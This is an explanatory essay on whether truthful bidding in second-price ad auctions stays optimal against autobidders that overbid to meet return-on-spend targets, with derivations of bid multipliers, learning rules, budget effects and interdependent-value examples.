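# Truthful Bidding Against Autobidders That Overbid to Meet Return-on-Spend Targets

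## Second-price auctions, truthful bids and autobidders

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins the item and pays the highest losing bid. If three firms bid $5, $3 and $2, the first firm gets the item for $3. A firm's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does. For this reason, the standard advice in auction theory is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder, which economists call truthful bidding.

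The advice matters in practice largely because of online advertising. When someone types a search or opens a web page, a platform auctions the right to show that person an ad. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) describes the usual model as a long series of such auctions, in each of which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. It calls this mechanism widely adopted, but not all ad auctions use it. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, in 2019. In November 2021 it did the same for the content, video and games parts of AdSense, its service for website owners, but not for the search and shopping parts.

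The standard advice to bid truthfully assumes bidders who judge each item by the gain it brings. Many rivals in ad auctions are now autobidders, programs that turn an advertiser's goal into a bid in each auction. The goal is typically an average over many auctions, and a program with such a goal can do better by bidding more for an item than the item is worth. Whether truthful bidding remains sound against such rivals depends on what "value", "worth" and "truthful" mean in this market.

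### Two kinds of bidder

A bidder's value for an item is the most it would pay for that item on its own. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2024) defines the value of an ad slot as the predicted chance that the ad leads to a conversion, such as a sale or sign-up, multiplied by the amount the advertiser will pay for a conversion. A shoe shop that will pay $50 for a sale has a value of $2 for a slot with a 4% chance of one. The platform usually supplies the 4% and the advertiser supplies the $50, so a "true" value usually depends on the platform's estimate.

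A utility maximiser, the standard bidder in economics textbooks, tries to maximise the value it wins minus the money it pays. A value maximiser tries to maximise the value it wins, and payment matters to it only through a constraint.

Two items are enough to show the difference. Suppose item A is worth $10 to a bidder and would cost $4, while item B is worth $5 and would cost $8. A utility maximiser buys only A and gains $6. A value maximiser whose only rule is that its total value must cover its total spend buys both, getting $15 of value for $12. Buying A leaves it with $6 of slack (value won minus money paid so far), and it uses half of that to cover the $3 loss on B. To win B, it has to overbid, offering more than $8 for an item worth $5. The next section derives a formula for the size of the overbid.

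*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by a group at Google, defines a general bidder that maximises value minus $\lambda$ times payment. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the utility maximiser, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the value maximiser.

### The return-on-spend constraint

Return on spend is value won divided by money spent. A return-on-spend (RoS) constraint requires total value to be at least a target multiple $\tau$ of total spend:

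$$\sum_j x_j v_j \;\ge\; \tau \sum_j p_j$$

Here $j$ runs over the auctions, $v_j$ is the bidder's value in auction $j$, $x_j$ is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and $p_j$ is what it pays. The constraint applies only to the sums, so a single purchase can miss the target badly if other purchases make up for it, as with item B.

Advertisers usually set the constraint as a target cost per acquisition (tCPA), a ceiling on the average cost of a conversion. A shop with a tCPA of $50 that spends $1,000 needs at least 20 sales. When sales differ in value, the shop can instead set a target return on ad spend (tRoAS), such as $4 of sales for every dollar of advertising. Raising a tCPA loosens the constraint, whereas raising a tRoAS tightens it.

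Dividing all of a bidder's values by that bidder's target $\tau$ turns the constraint into "total value must be at least total spend", which avoids tracking a different target for every bidder. For the shop that wants $4 of sales per dollar, a slot with expected sales of $8 has a rescaled value of $2. The shop with the $50 tCPA needs no rescaling, because its value of $2 for a 4% chance of a sale already includes the target. Rescaling does not change which set of items is best for a value maximiser, since it divides all values by the same number. Li and Tang use the same convention and note that changing a bidder's tCPA by some factor is the same as scaling all its values by that factor. From here on, all values are rescaled and every target is 1.

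The rescaled value is the price at which a slot, bought alone, would exactly meet the advertiser's target. "Overbidding" means bidding above that price, which does not necessarily lose money. Suppose the shoe shop makes $80 on each sale before advertising costs and set a target of $50 per sale. An autobidder that bids as though a sale were worth $65 is overbidding by 30%, but the shop would still profit from a sale bought at that price. How much an overbid really costs an advertiser depends on how it chose its target, and rivals cannot see how it chose.

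Many campaigns also have a budget constraint, a cap on total spend, and their behaviour depends on which limit they reach first. A campaign limited by its budget may do better than its target, according to Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies*, which announced a new treatment of such campaigns after August 17, 2026. Campaigns with enough budget keep their old behaviour and grow in line with the stated target, as Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* explains. Because the RoS constraint limits this second group, these campaigns are the natural place to look for overbidding.

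### Advertiser, autobidder, auction

*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) divides the market into three layers, and most confusion about the market comes from failing to distinguish them.

The advertiser, at the top, chooses a goal and some constraints and then does little else. *TUGB* (2026), a paper on bidding software, gives a typical case in which an advertiser on JD.com, a large e-commerce platform, enters a tCPA and a total budget for a campaign but no bids.

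The autobidder receives the target, takes a predicted value for each slot as it comes up, and submits a bid. In the simplest design, which Li and Tang describe as among the most common in the industry, it multiplies all its values by one number, the bid multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.3, it bids $2.60 for the $2 slot and $13 for a $10 slot. The predictions can be very fine-grained. Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists device, location, time of day, browser and the exact search query among the signals behind each bid, and gives the example of a shoe retailer whose bid may differ between "leather boots" and "boot repairs".

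The bottom layer is the auction for the individual slot. In the standard model, it receives only the bids, not the advertiser's target. Prices do go back to the autobidder, however. Aggarwal and colleagues explain that, in practice, an autobidder estimates its bidding parameters from past data and then corrects them with a control loop as results arrive. The price paid in one auction can therefore change the same advertiser's bid in a different one.

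Aggarwal and colleagues point out that either the platform or an outside firm may own the middle layer. Li and Tang stress that when the platform owns it, one company predicts the values, runs the competing bidders and writes the auction rules. The advertiser then decides very little besides what target to enter.

Advertisers use autobidders because they take part in so many simultaneous auctions, one or more for each keyword, that managing them directly became impractical (*Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms*, 2026). They choose a value target over a profit goal partly because, as *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) observes, firms tend to fix a budget in advance and then seek as much reach as it will buy. Firms can also check afterwards whether the program met a value target, whereas checking a profit goal means working out what would have happened under other bids. Maximising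 utility also requires putting a money value on a click or a view, which is often impossible.

How common target-based bidding is depends on the type of campaign. The best recent figures come from Adalysis' *What's the most popular Google Ads bid strategy?* (2025), which studied 16,825 Google search campaigns over three months of 2025. Among campaigns that had conversions and did not advertise on the advertiser's own brand name, the most common strategy was Max Conversions, which seeks as many conversions as the budget allows, with no target. Target CPA came second, and manual bidding accounted for 9%. Among brand campaigns, 80% used Target CPA or Target ROAS, including 60% that used Target CPA.

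Adalysis sells campaign-management software, so its sample may not match Google's whole market. It also counts campaigns rather than dollars, which probably understates the importance of targets. More than half of the campaigns with over 1,000 conversions a month used Target CPA, and a bidder is likely to meet those large campaigns more often than their number implies. Google says on an undated page, *Nespresso boosts direct-to-consumer revenue by leveraging AI-powered Search campaigns*, that more than 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding. That figure includes strategies with no target, so it doesn't show how many rivals have an RoS constraint. Li and Tang go further and write that such autobidders dominate market share in many regions of the world.

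### Revenue and liquid welfare

Two totals measure how well such a market performs. Revenue is the sum of all payments to the platform. Liquid welfare is the most that a seller who knew every target and budget could collect for the items each bidder won. A value maximiser with an RoS constraint and no budget contributes the value of what it won. A budget caps that contribution, so an advertiser that wins slots worth $1,400 on a budget of $1,000 contributes $1,000.

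Without the cap, a bidder with very high values and almost no money would dominate the total, and no auction could come close to the outcome counted as best, which is giving that bidder everything. Dobzinski and Leme introduced liquid welfare in 2014, and Aggarwal and colleagues report that researchers use it instead of ordinary welfare to avoid this problem.

Revenue cannot exceed liquid welfare, because no advertiser pays more than its constraints allow. The two are equal when every advertiser has reached either its target or its budget. The value maximiser in the two-item example adds $15 to liquid welfare and $12 to revenue, and it would spend the remaining $3 of slack if a third item were available at a low enough price. Value maximisers usually find a way to spend their slack, so the revenue they generate tends to be close to their liquid welfare. Utility maximisers deliberately leave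 a gap between the two, which they keep as profit.

### Three questions that share the word "truthful"

An auction is incentive compatible when telling the truth is a best strategy. With autobidders in the market, the term means little unless one specifies what bidders are truthful about and how the other bidders behave.

Suppose for now that the shoe shop bids by hand for the $2 slot, as a utility maximiser. Several of its rivals are autobidders that bid above their own values, and their bids stay the same whatever the shop does. Is $2 still the shop's best bid? This is the textbook question, which considers one auction at a time, except that some rivals overbid.

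However, rivals' bids may change in response to the shop's bid. In a second-price auction, the highest losing bid sets the winner's price. If the shop loses the slot to an autobidder, the autobidder may pay the shop's $2 bid, using up slack that it would otherwise have spent elsewhere. Its multiplier may then change, and with it the price of every other slot the shop wants. Li and Tang trace much of what is peculiar about these markets to the winner's dependence on the runner-up. The second question is therefore whether bidding one's value is best when rivals' bids react to it. Answering it requires considering all the auctions together, over enough time for the reactions to happen.

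Both questions are about bidders who choose their own bids. The manual campaigns in the Adalysis sample are the obvious example, although the firm warns that outside scripts run some of them, and these only look manual to Google.

An advertiser that uses an autobidder reports a target instead of a bid, and it could report a false one. The shop that will pay up to $50 per sale could enter $45 or $55. Alimohammadi and colleagues model this as a two-stage game in which advertisers submit their constraints and the autobidders then settle into a stable set of bids. A false report can therefore change rivals' bids as well as the advertiser's own. They call an auction auto-bidding incentive compatible (AIC) when no advertiser gains by giving its autobidder a false target or budget. They use "truthful" for the older property that a profit-maximising bidder does best to bid its value. This property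 does not guarantee AIC, because it doesn't cover what advertisers report to their autobidders.

The answers follow the order of the questions, with some groundwork between them. The size of the overbidding comes first because it determines the bids a truthful bidder faces, and the case of fixed rival bids follows directly from it. The case where rivals react is harder because how autobidders respond to a bid depends on where their multipliers settle, so that is covered before the second question. The choice of what target to report depends on the same reactions and comes after that.

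## How far a return-on-spend autobidder overbids

The value maximiser in the two-item example overbid to spend the slack from an item it won cheaply. An autobidder with an RoS constraint does the same across all its auctions, raising its bids until the items it buys above value use up the slack.

Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, illustrate this with four items.

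| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $3 | $5 | $7 | $6 |
| Price (highest rival bid) | $2 | $5 | $8 | $12 |
| Price divided by value | 0.67 | 1 | 1.14 | 2 |
| Truthful bid | $3 | $5 | $7 | $6 |
| Bid at a multiplier of 7/6 | $3.50 | $5.83 | $8.17 | $7 |

With truthful bids, the autobidder wins items 1 and 2, provided it wins the tie on item 2. It gets $8 of value for $7, which leaves $1 of slack. At a multiplier of 7/6 it also wins item 3, paying $8 for something worth $7. That uses up the slack, bringing the total to $15 of value for $15. It can't buy item 4 because that item costs $6 more than it is worth.

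The choice of 7/6 is partly arbitrary. Any multiplier above 8/7 and below 2 wins the same three items at the same prices.

### The bid formula

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, derived a formula for the bid from a linear programme. Suppose that the autobidder knows every price in advance and that rivals' bids stay the same whatever it does. Let $v_j$ be the value of item $j$, $p_j$ its price and $x_j$ the share of it that the autobidder wins, with fractions allowed for now. The autobidder's problem is

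$$\max_x \sum_j v_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j (v_j - p_j)\,x_j \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le x_j \le 1.$$

The first constraint is the RoS constraint with a target of 1, and its left-hand side is the slack.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme that puts a price on each constraint of the first. Here $\lambda$ is the price of the RoS constraint and $\delta_j$ is the price of the limit of one unit of item $j$:

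$$\min_{\lambda,\,\delta} \sum_j \delta_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_j \ge v_j + \lambda (v_j - p_j), \qquad \delta_j \ge 0, \quad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Any solution of the dual puts a ceiling on what the autobidder can win. Its total value cannot exceed its total value plus $\lambda$ times its slack, since the slack is never negative, and that sum cannot exceed $\sum_j \delta_j$. At the optimum the ceiling and the value won are equal. This can happen only if the autobidder wins every item for which $v_j + \lambda(v_j - p_j)$ is positive and loses every item for which it is negative. Rearranging, it should win item $j$ when

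$$p_j < \left(1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) v_j.$$

In a second-price auction a bid wins when it is above the highest rival bid. The autobidder can therefore get the right set of items, apart from ties, by bidding

$$b_j = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) v_j.$$

The bid multiplier is $1 + 1/\lambda$. The derivation assumed known prices, but the bid depends only on the item's value and $\lambda$, so the autobidder can compute it before seeing the price.

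For the four items, with $\lambda = 6$, the expression $v_j + \lambda(v_j - p_j)$ equals 9, 5, 1 and −30. The positive terms sum to 15, so no bidding strategy that meets the return-on-spend target could win more than $15 of value, even if the autobidder could buy fractions of items. The multiplier is $1 + 1/6 = 7/6$.

The price $\lambda$ measures how much more value the autobidder could win with another dollar of slack. In the example, an extra dollar of slack would let it win a sixth of item 4, and that sixth is worth $1. Losing a dollar of slack would make it give up item 3, worth $7. Every $\lambda$ from 1 to 7 therefore solves the dual, giving multipliers from 2 down to 8/7. With thousands of small items, the gap between the value gained and the value lost mostly disappears, and $\lambda$ is close to a single number. When slack is scarce, $\lambda$ is high and the overbid is small. The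 multiplier is 1.1 at $\lambda = 10$ and 3 at $\lambda = 0.5$.

### One multiplier for every item

An autobidder gains nothing by bidding different multiples of its value on different items, such as three times its value on some and half on others. This is because its problem is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of objects. When the objects can be divided, the best method is to take them in order of value per unit of space, highest first. Similarly, the autobidder does best by buying items in order of price divided by value, lowest first, until the slack runs out.

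Suppose an autobidder broke the cheapest-first order by buying an item at 1.5 times its value while passing up one at 1.2 times its value. Moving a dollar of spending from the first item to the second would lose $0.67 of value and gain $0.83. Total value would rise with no change in spend, so the original purchases were not the best available. *Multi-Channel Auction Design in the Autobidding World* (2023) builds its proof on an exchange of this kind. It starts the multiplier at zero and raises it, and each item comes within reach exactly when it is the best bargain left. A single multiplier $m$ wins every item whose price is below $m$ times its value, which is the cheapest-first order with a cut-off at $m$.

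Real ad slots are indivisible, so a single multiplier can fall slightly short of the best possible bidding. For example, an autobidder might have $1 of slack and two items left to consider, one worth $7 at a price of $8.50 and the other worth $2 at a price of $2.60. It could afford the second item alone, which uses only $0.60 of slack. But the first item has a lower price per dollar of value, so any multiplier high enough to win the second wins both, and together they use $2.10. The first item alone would use $1.50, which is also too much, so with one multiplier the autobidder can win neither.

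The loss is small in a large market. For a single constraint, Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta prove that the formula falls short of the optimum by at most the value of two ad impressions and breaks the constraint by at most two impressions. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, put the loss from using one multiplier at no more than one item.

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta show that, for auctions that sell several positions on a page at once, the formula is optimal if and only if the auction is truthful for profit-maximising bidders. A truthful auction gives each bidder the position that would be most profitable if its value equalled its bid, and the linear programme picks the same position. An auction that is not truthful assigns a different position for some bids.

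How much an autobidder overbids depends on the pricing rule. In a first-price auction, an autobidder that uses one multiplier pays that multiplier times its value for everything it wins, so any multiplier above 1 breaks the return-on-spend constraint. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) accordingly finds that the best single multiplier for a tCPA bidder with no budget is 1. At that multiplier, the bidder pays its full value for every win, so no win creates slack in the constraint.

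A first-price autobidder can still gain by using different multipliers for different groups of searches. *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2023) simulated this in about 4.5 trillion runs of synthetic ad auctions, letting each autobidder set separate multipliers for finer and finer groups of searches. This lowered total welfare in first-price auctions but made no difference in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, the truthful extension of the second-price auction to several slots. Both results match the theory, but the simulations assumed perfectly accurate predictions of clicks and sales, which no live system has.

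An autobidder also has no reason to set its multiplier below 1. An item that costs less than its value adds both value and slack in the return-on-spend constraint, so an autobidder that bids below value passes up purchases that help it in both ways. *Individual Welfare Guarantees in the Autobidding World with Machine-learned Advice* (Deng, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2022) states that some multiplier of at least 1 is always optimal in truthful auctions. It also states that truthful bidding weakly dominates any multiplier below 1, meaning that the lower multiplier never wins more value, whatever rivals bid, and sometimes wins less.

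Slack is value minus payment, the quantity a utility maximiser tries to maximise. Paes Leme and colleagues point out that it rises or stays level as the multiplier increases to 1, then falls or stays level. A utility maximiser therefore stops at a multiplier of 1, which is truthful bidding, while a value maximiser keeps raising the multiplier until the slack reaches zero.

### What determines the size of the overbid

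With many small items, the best multiplier is the one at which the autobidder pays, on average, exactly what its purchases are worth. How far it overbids therefore depends on the prices of the available items relative to their values.

Suppose every item is worth $1 to the autobidder and prices are spread evenly from zero to some amount above $2. The autobidder can buy everything priced below $2 and still pay $1 on average, so its multiplier is 2. If prices start at $0.50, the multiplier falls to 1.5, and if they start at $0.90, it falls to 1.1. In this simple market, the autobidder overbids by the difference between an item's value and the lowest price.

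The multiplier also depends on the supply of expensive items. If prices again start at zero, but there are twice as many items at each price above $1 as at each price below it, the slack from the cheap items runs out sooner and the multiplier is about 1.7 instead of 2.

An autobidder with an RoS target does not always overbid. Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang (2022), in *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers*, define $\beta$ as the average slack per auction that truthful bidding would produce. They note that when $\beta$ is zero, the best an autobidder can do is bid its value every time. A rival with an RoS target therefore behaves like a truthful bidder in a market where it never wins anything for less than its value.

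At the other extreme, the multiplier has no upper limit. The following example comes from Deng and colleagues' paper on welfare guarantees, with dollar amounts added. An autobidder values one item at $5 and another at $10. The highest rival bid is $10 on the first item and zero on the second. Winning the second item for nothing gives the autobidder $10 of slack, which more than covers the $5 loss on the first. Any multiplier above 2 wins both items and leaves $5 of slack with nothing left to buy.

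In the linear programme, the constraint does not bind, so $\lambda$ is zero and $1 + 1/\lambda$ is infinite. This autobidder wins the same items at the same cost with a multiplier of 3 or 300. But a competitor who wants the $5 item has to pay the autobidder's bid to win it, which is $15 with a multiplier of 3 and $1,500 with a multiplier of 300. Yang and colleagues likewise set no upper limit on the multipliers of value maximisers with return targets.

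### How the autobidder finds its multiplier

Prices are not known in advance, so a real autobidder has to learn its multiplier as it bids. Paes Leme and colleagues describe the basic rule as raising the multiplier while there is slack and lowering it when spending has exceeded value. They model this as a multiplier that changes at a rate equal to the current slack, which is a simple form of the PID controller also used to regulate heating and air conditioning. If the multiplier always stays between 0 and some bound $B$, the average overspend after time $T$ is at most $B/T$, so the autobidder meets its target in the long run.

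Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang give a version with stronger guarantees. After auction $t$ the autobidder computes the slack it gained there, $g_t = v_t x_t - p_t$, where $p_t$ is what it actually paid and $g_t$ is negative for an item that cost more than its value. It then updates its estimate of $\lambda$:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t \, e^{-\alpha g_t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 1.$$

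Here $T$ is the total number of auctions, and values and payments are at most 1. The method is a form of online mirror descent, a standard technique for updating a quantity as data arrive. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, place it in a family of algorithms that all bid $(1 + 1/\lambda_t)v_t$ but update $\lambda_t$ differently.

Multiplying the updates together gives a direct link between the multiplier and the total slack $S$ gained so far:

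$$m = 1 + e^{S/\sqrt{T}}.$$

The autobidder starts at a multiplier of 2. Over 10,000 auctions with values of up to $1, $50 of slack raises the multiplier to about 2.65, and a $100 overspend lowers it to about 1.37. The multiplier stays above 1 however large the overspend.

The same equation shows why this autobidder tends to miss its target slightly. If the best multiplier in its market is 1.1, it can keep using that multiplier only while it is about $230 overspent. This overspend grows with $\sqrt{T}$, so over a million auctions it is about $2,300, which is a tenth as much per auction.

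Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang prove that the autobidder's total overspend over $T$ auctions is at most $2\sqrt{T}\log T$, whatever items and prices come up. This is large for a small campaign, about $1,840 for 10,000 auctions, but it shrinks relative to $T$ as the campaign grows. They also bound regret, the expected gap between the value the autobidder wins and the most it could have won had it known every auction beforehand. Regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ if items and prices are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

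For advertisers that accept no overspend, Feng and colleagues have the autobidder bid truthfully until it has built up $2\sqrt{T}\log T$ of slack, and only then run the learning algorithm. The slack covers the worst overspend that can follow, so the autobidder never ends below its target, and regret rises only to the order of $\sqrt{T}\log T$. The proof requires $\beta$ to be a fixed positive number. The paper also suggests a more practical version that pauses the algorithm and bids truthfully whenever the constraint is about to fail, but it proves no regret bound for this version. Either autobidder bids exactly its value for part of the campaign and well above it for the rest.

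All of these regret guarantees apply to one autobidder in a market that does not respond to it. Yang and colleagues prove that these guarantees do not carry over in general when every bidder is learning at once, as discussed in the section on where autobidders' bids settle.

### Why a budget works differently

A budget has the opposite effect on a utility maximiser. Let $\mu$ be the price of the budget constraint, the extra utility that another dollar of budget would bring. Winning item $j$ is worth $v_j - p_j$ minus $\mu p_j$ for the budget it uses up, so the bidder should win when $p_j$ is below $v_j/(1+\mu)$. The bid is

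$$b_j = \frac{v_j}{1 + \mu},$$

which is never above value. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) proves that one multiplier is again a best response, as long as the bidder can take part of an item on which it ties. This is a reasonable assumption in advertising, where an "item" can stand for thousands of similar impressions. The multiplier falls below 1 only if truthful bidding would exceed the budget, as *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026) notes.

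In the four-item market, a utility maximiser with a $5 budget could not afford to bid truthfully, because items 1 and 2 together cost $7. At a multiplier of 0.9, it bids $2.70 and $4.50 for them and wins only item 1. It loses no utility by missing item 2, because that item's price equals its value.

Many value maximisers have both a budget and an RoS target. Their bid, in Feng and colleagues' derivation, is

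$$b_j = \frac{1 + \lambda}{\mu + \lambda}\, v_j,$$

where $\mu$ is now the extra value that another dollar of budget would bring. With $\lambda = 1$ the multiplier is 2 when the budget is ample and $\mu$ is zero, 1.33 when $\mu$ is 0.5, and 0.5 when $\mu$ is 3. It is above 1 exactly when $\mu$ is below 1. The floor of 1 on the multiplier therefore applies only to campaigns without a binding budget. A value maximiser whose money runs out while there are still items on sale below their value will bid below value, like the utility maximiser. This is why a campaign limited by its budget can do better than its target.

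## When rivals' bids are fixed, truthful bidding is still best

A utility maximiser with no budget or target of its own does best to bid its value, even if every rival overbids. William Vickrey published the argument for this in 1961. It applies to autobidding rivals because it makes no assumption about why rivals bid as they do, but it requires their bids to stay the same whatever the bidder does.

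### The proof

Let $v$ be the shoe shop's value for a slot, $b$ its bid and $d$ the highest rival bid. The shop's gain is

$$u(b) = \begin{cases} v - d & \text{if } b > d \\ 0 & \text{if } b < d. \end{cases}$$

The shop's bid decides whether it wins but doesn't affect the price $d$. The shop therefore wants to win when $d$ is below $v$ and lose when $d$ is above $v$, and bidding $v$ achieves both.

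If the shop bids more than $v$, the result changes only if $d$ falls between $v$ and the higher bid. The shop then wins at a loss of $d - v$, whereas with a truthful bid it would have lost nothing. If the shop bids less than $v$, the result changes only if $d$ falls between the lower bid and $v$, and the shop misses a gain of $v - d$. If $d$ equals $v$, winning and losing are both worth zero.

Truthful bidding is therefore weakly dominant, meaning no other bid ever does better and every other bid sometimes does worse. The shop doesn't need to know $d$ or guess how its rivals chose their bids. A fixed reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, counts as one more rival bid.

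The result extends to many auctions by adding up the gains from each one. Guan and colleagues use this step to compare truthful bidding with an autobidder's bids over a long series of auctions. Truthful bidding earns at least as much total utility for any sequence of values and outside bids, however prices move, because it does at least as well in each auction separately. The argument requires that the shop's bid in one auction not change the price in another.

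### What an overbidding rival costs

Suppose the shop values a slot at $2 and its only rival is an autobidder that values the slot at $1.50.

| Rival's multiplier | Rival's bid | Shop's gain if it bids $2 | Shop's gain if it copies the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 1.2 | $1.80 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 1.5 | $2.25 | $0 | −$0.25 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $0 | −$1.00 |

As the rival overbids by more, the shop first pays a higher price and then loses the slot, although it values the slot more than the rival does. The shop is worse off, but it has no better bid than $2. If it overbid too, it would only win back slots that cost more than they are worth to it.

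The same thing happens on average over many slots. Liu and Shen (2023), in *Auto-bidding with Budget and ROI Constrained Buyers*, work through an example in which a bidder's value and the highest rival bid are independent and each spread evenly between 0 and 10. In dollars, a truthful bidder wins half the auctions and gains $1.67 per auction entered. Now let rivals multiply all their bids by $m$, and let the bidder multiply its values by some $k$ no larger than $m$. Its average gain becomes

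$$\frac{5}{3m}\left[1 - (1-k)^2\right].$$

The more rivals overbid, the less a bidder gains, but its best $k$ is always 1, which means bidding truthfully. If rivals overbid by 50%, a truthful bidder wins a third of the auctions and gains an average of $1.11 per auction. If it also overbids by 50%, it wins half of them again, but its average gain falls to $0.83. If the bidder and its rivals all bid double their values, its average gain is zero.

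The formula also shows that small mistakes are cheap. Bidding 10% too high or too low costs 1% of the gain in this example.

### The bidder has no constraint of its own

The adding-up step fails if a constraint links the auctions, because winning one slot can then mean giving up another. This is why a value maximiser with an RoS target overbids and a utility maximiser with a tight budget bids below its value. Liu and Shen prove that a utility maximiser with a return target also has a best multiplier no higher than 1.

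In their example, truthful bidding returns $2 of value per dollar spent. A bidder that requires $2.50 per dollar has to lower its multiplier to 0.8. A bidder that only requires value to cover spending can keep bidding truthfully, because a truthful bidder never pays more than its value.

A budget also makes the best bid depend on what rivals do. With $0.60 to spend per auction, the best multiplier in the example is 0.6. If rivals raise all their bids by 50%, the best multiplier rises to about 0.73, because the bidder wins less often and its money lasts longer. In a market where the bidder kept winning the same slots at higher prices, it would run out of money sooner and have to bid less.

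Slots can also depend on each other even when bidders have no financial constraints. Suppose five bidders, with values spread evenly over the same range, each want only one of two identical items sold one after the other. If everyone bids optimally, each bids 75% of its value for the first item, because a bidder that loses it still has a chance to buy the second.

Auctions that sell several positions on a page can cause a similar problem. In the generalised second-price auction, each winner pays the next-highest bid for each click. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 80, the shop values a click at $2, and its rivals bid $1.90 and $0.50 per click. A truthful bid wins the top position and gains $10. A bid of $1.80 wins the second position and gains $120. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction avoids this problem, and *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* notes that a multiplier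 of 1 always maximises utility in that auction.

### Winning reveals nothing about the value

A bidder doesn't need to know its value exactly. If the platform's predictions are right on average and rivals' bids carry no information about the errors, the proof works with the predicted value in place of $v$. This substitution can fail when a rival's bid is also evidence of what the slot is worth to the shop.

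*A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) sets out the classic model of this situation, in which the winner's payoff may depend on its own tastes, other bidders' preferences and the item's quality. Winning then suggests that the others thought poorly of the item. A bidder that ignores this tends to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

In the "wallet game", two bidders each look into their own wallet and then bid for the combined contents of both. In the symmetric equilibrium, each bids twice the amount in their own wallet (Levin and Kagel, 2003, *Almost Common Values Auctions Revisited*). If the bids tie, the wallets hold equal amounts, so each bid equals the combined contents.

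Overbidding by a rival does change the best response here. Suppose the shop's wallet holds $x$, the rival's holds $y$, and the rival bids $cy$. If the shop wins, it gains $x + y - cy$, which is positive only when $y$ is below $x/(c-1)$. Its best bid is therefore

$$b = \frac{c}{c-1}\,x.$$

With $1 in its wallet, the shop should bid $2 against a rival that bids double the amount in its own wallet, $1.50 against one that bids triple and $1.25 against one that bids five times the amount. The more aggressive the rival, the less money it must have in its wallet when it loses.

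Levin and Kagel describe an extreme case with two bidders. If one values the prize even slightly more than the other, there is an equilibrium in which the bidder with the higher value always wins and the other bids only $x$. With evenly spread amounts, the seller's revenue falls by 25%. The effect is no longer this extreme when there are two or more ordinary bidders, because the bid that an ordinary bidder has to beat may come from another ordinary bidder. An aggressive rival is therefore less of a worry when there are many other bidders.

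Bidding one's best estimate can lose money in such a market. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses a version of the game with amounts between $1 and $4, in which a bidder holding $1 expects the prize to be worth $3.50. If it bids $3.50 against a rival who bids double the amount the rival holds, it wins a quarter of the time and loses money on every win, with an average loss of about $0.38 per win. Its equilibrium bid is $2.

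Ad auctions can have the same problem because different advertisers' predictions rely on the same facts about the user. Banchio, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Autobidding with Interdependent Values*, point out that the runner-up's bid then gives information about the slot's value as well as affecting the price. Their central example includes slots that the platform predicts are worth $0.40, which is correct on average. Half of these slots are really worth $0.20 and cost $0.24, and the other half are worth $0.60 and cost $0.64. An advertiser that bids $0.40 wins only the cheaper half and loses $0.04 on each slot it wins.

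The full example is worse for an autobidder with an RoS target because it adds slots with predictions above $0.50 that cost exactly what they are worth. Any multiplier high enough to win those slots also wins the overpriced ones, so no single multiplier can win slots without missing the target. The autobidder could still meet its target by bidding just above its prediction on the slots predicted above $0.50 and nothing on the rest.

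Banchio and colleagues also show that the harm to the market has no upper limit. Suppose one of ten advertisers, picked at random, would get $5 from a slot and the other nine would get nothing, so the prediction for each is $0.50. An eleventh advertiser is certain to get $1, so it wins every time, although information elsewhere in the auction identifies the advertiser that would get $5. Every bidder in this equilibrium has a multiplier of 1, so the loss doesn't come from overbidding.

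The proposed remedy is the contextual second-price auction. The platform uses everyone's predictions to re-estimate what the slot is worth to each advertiser, then scales each bid up or down in proportion. In the $0.40 example, the shop's bid becomes $0.20 on the slots worth $0.20 and $0.60 on those worth $0.60, so it rightly loses both kinds. This makes bidding the prediction safe again and a single multiplier optimal again for an autobidder. But the auction works only if the platform has every bidder's prediction and combines them correctly.

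### Today's bid does not change later auctions

Truthful bidding is still best against a fixed reserve price, but sellers often base reserves on past bids. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, warn that advertisers may then bid below value to keep later prices down.

Suppose the shop is the only bidder for ten identical slots worth $2 each. The reserve starts at $1 and rises permanently to $1.60 after any bid above $1.80. If the shop bids $2 every time, it gains $1 on the first slot and $0.40 on each of the other nine, a total of $4.60. If it bids $1.70 every time, the reserve stays at $1 and it gains $10.

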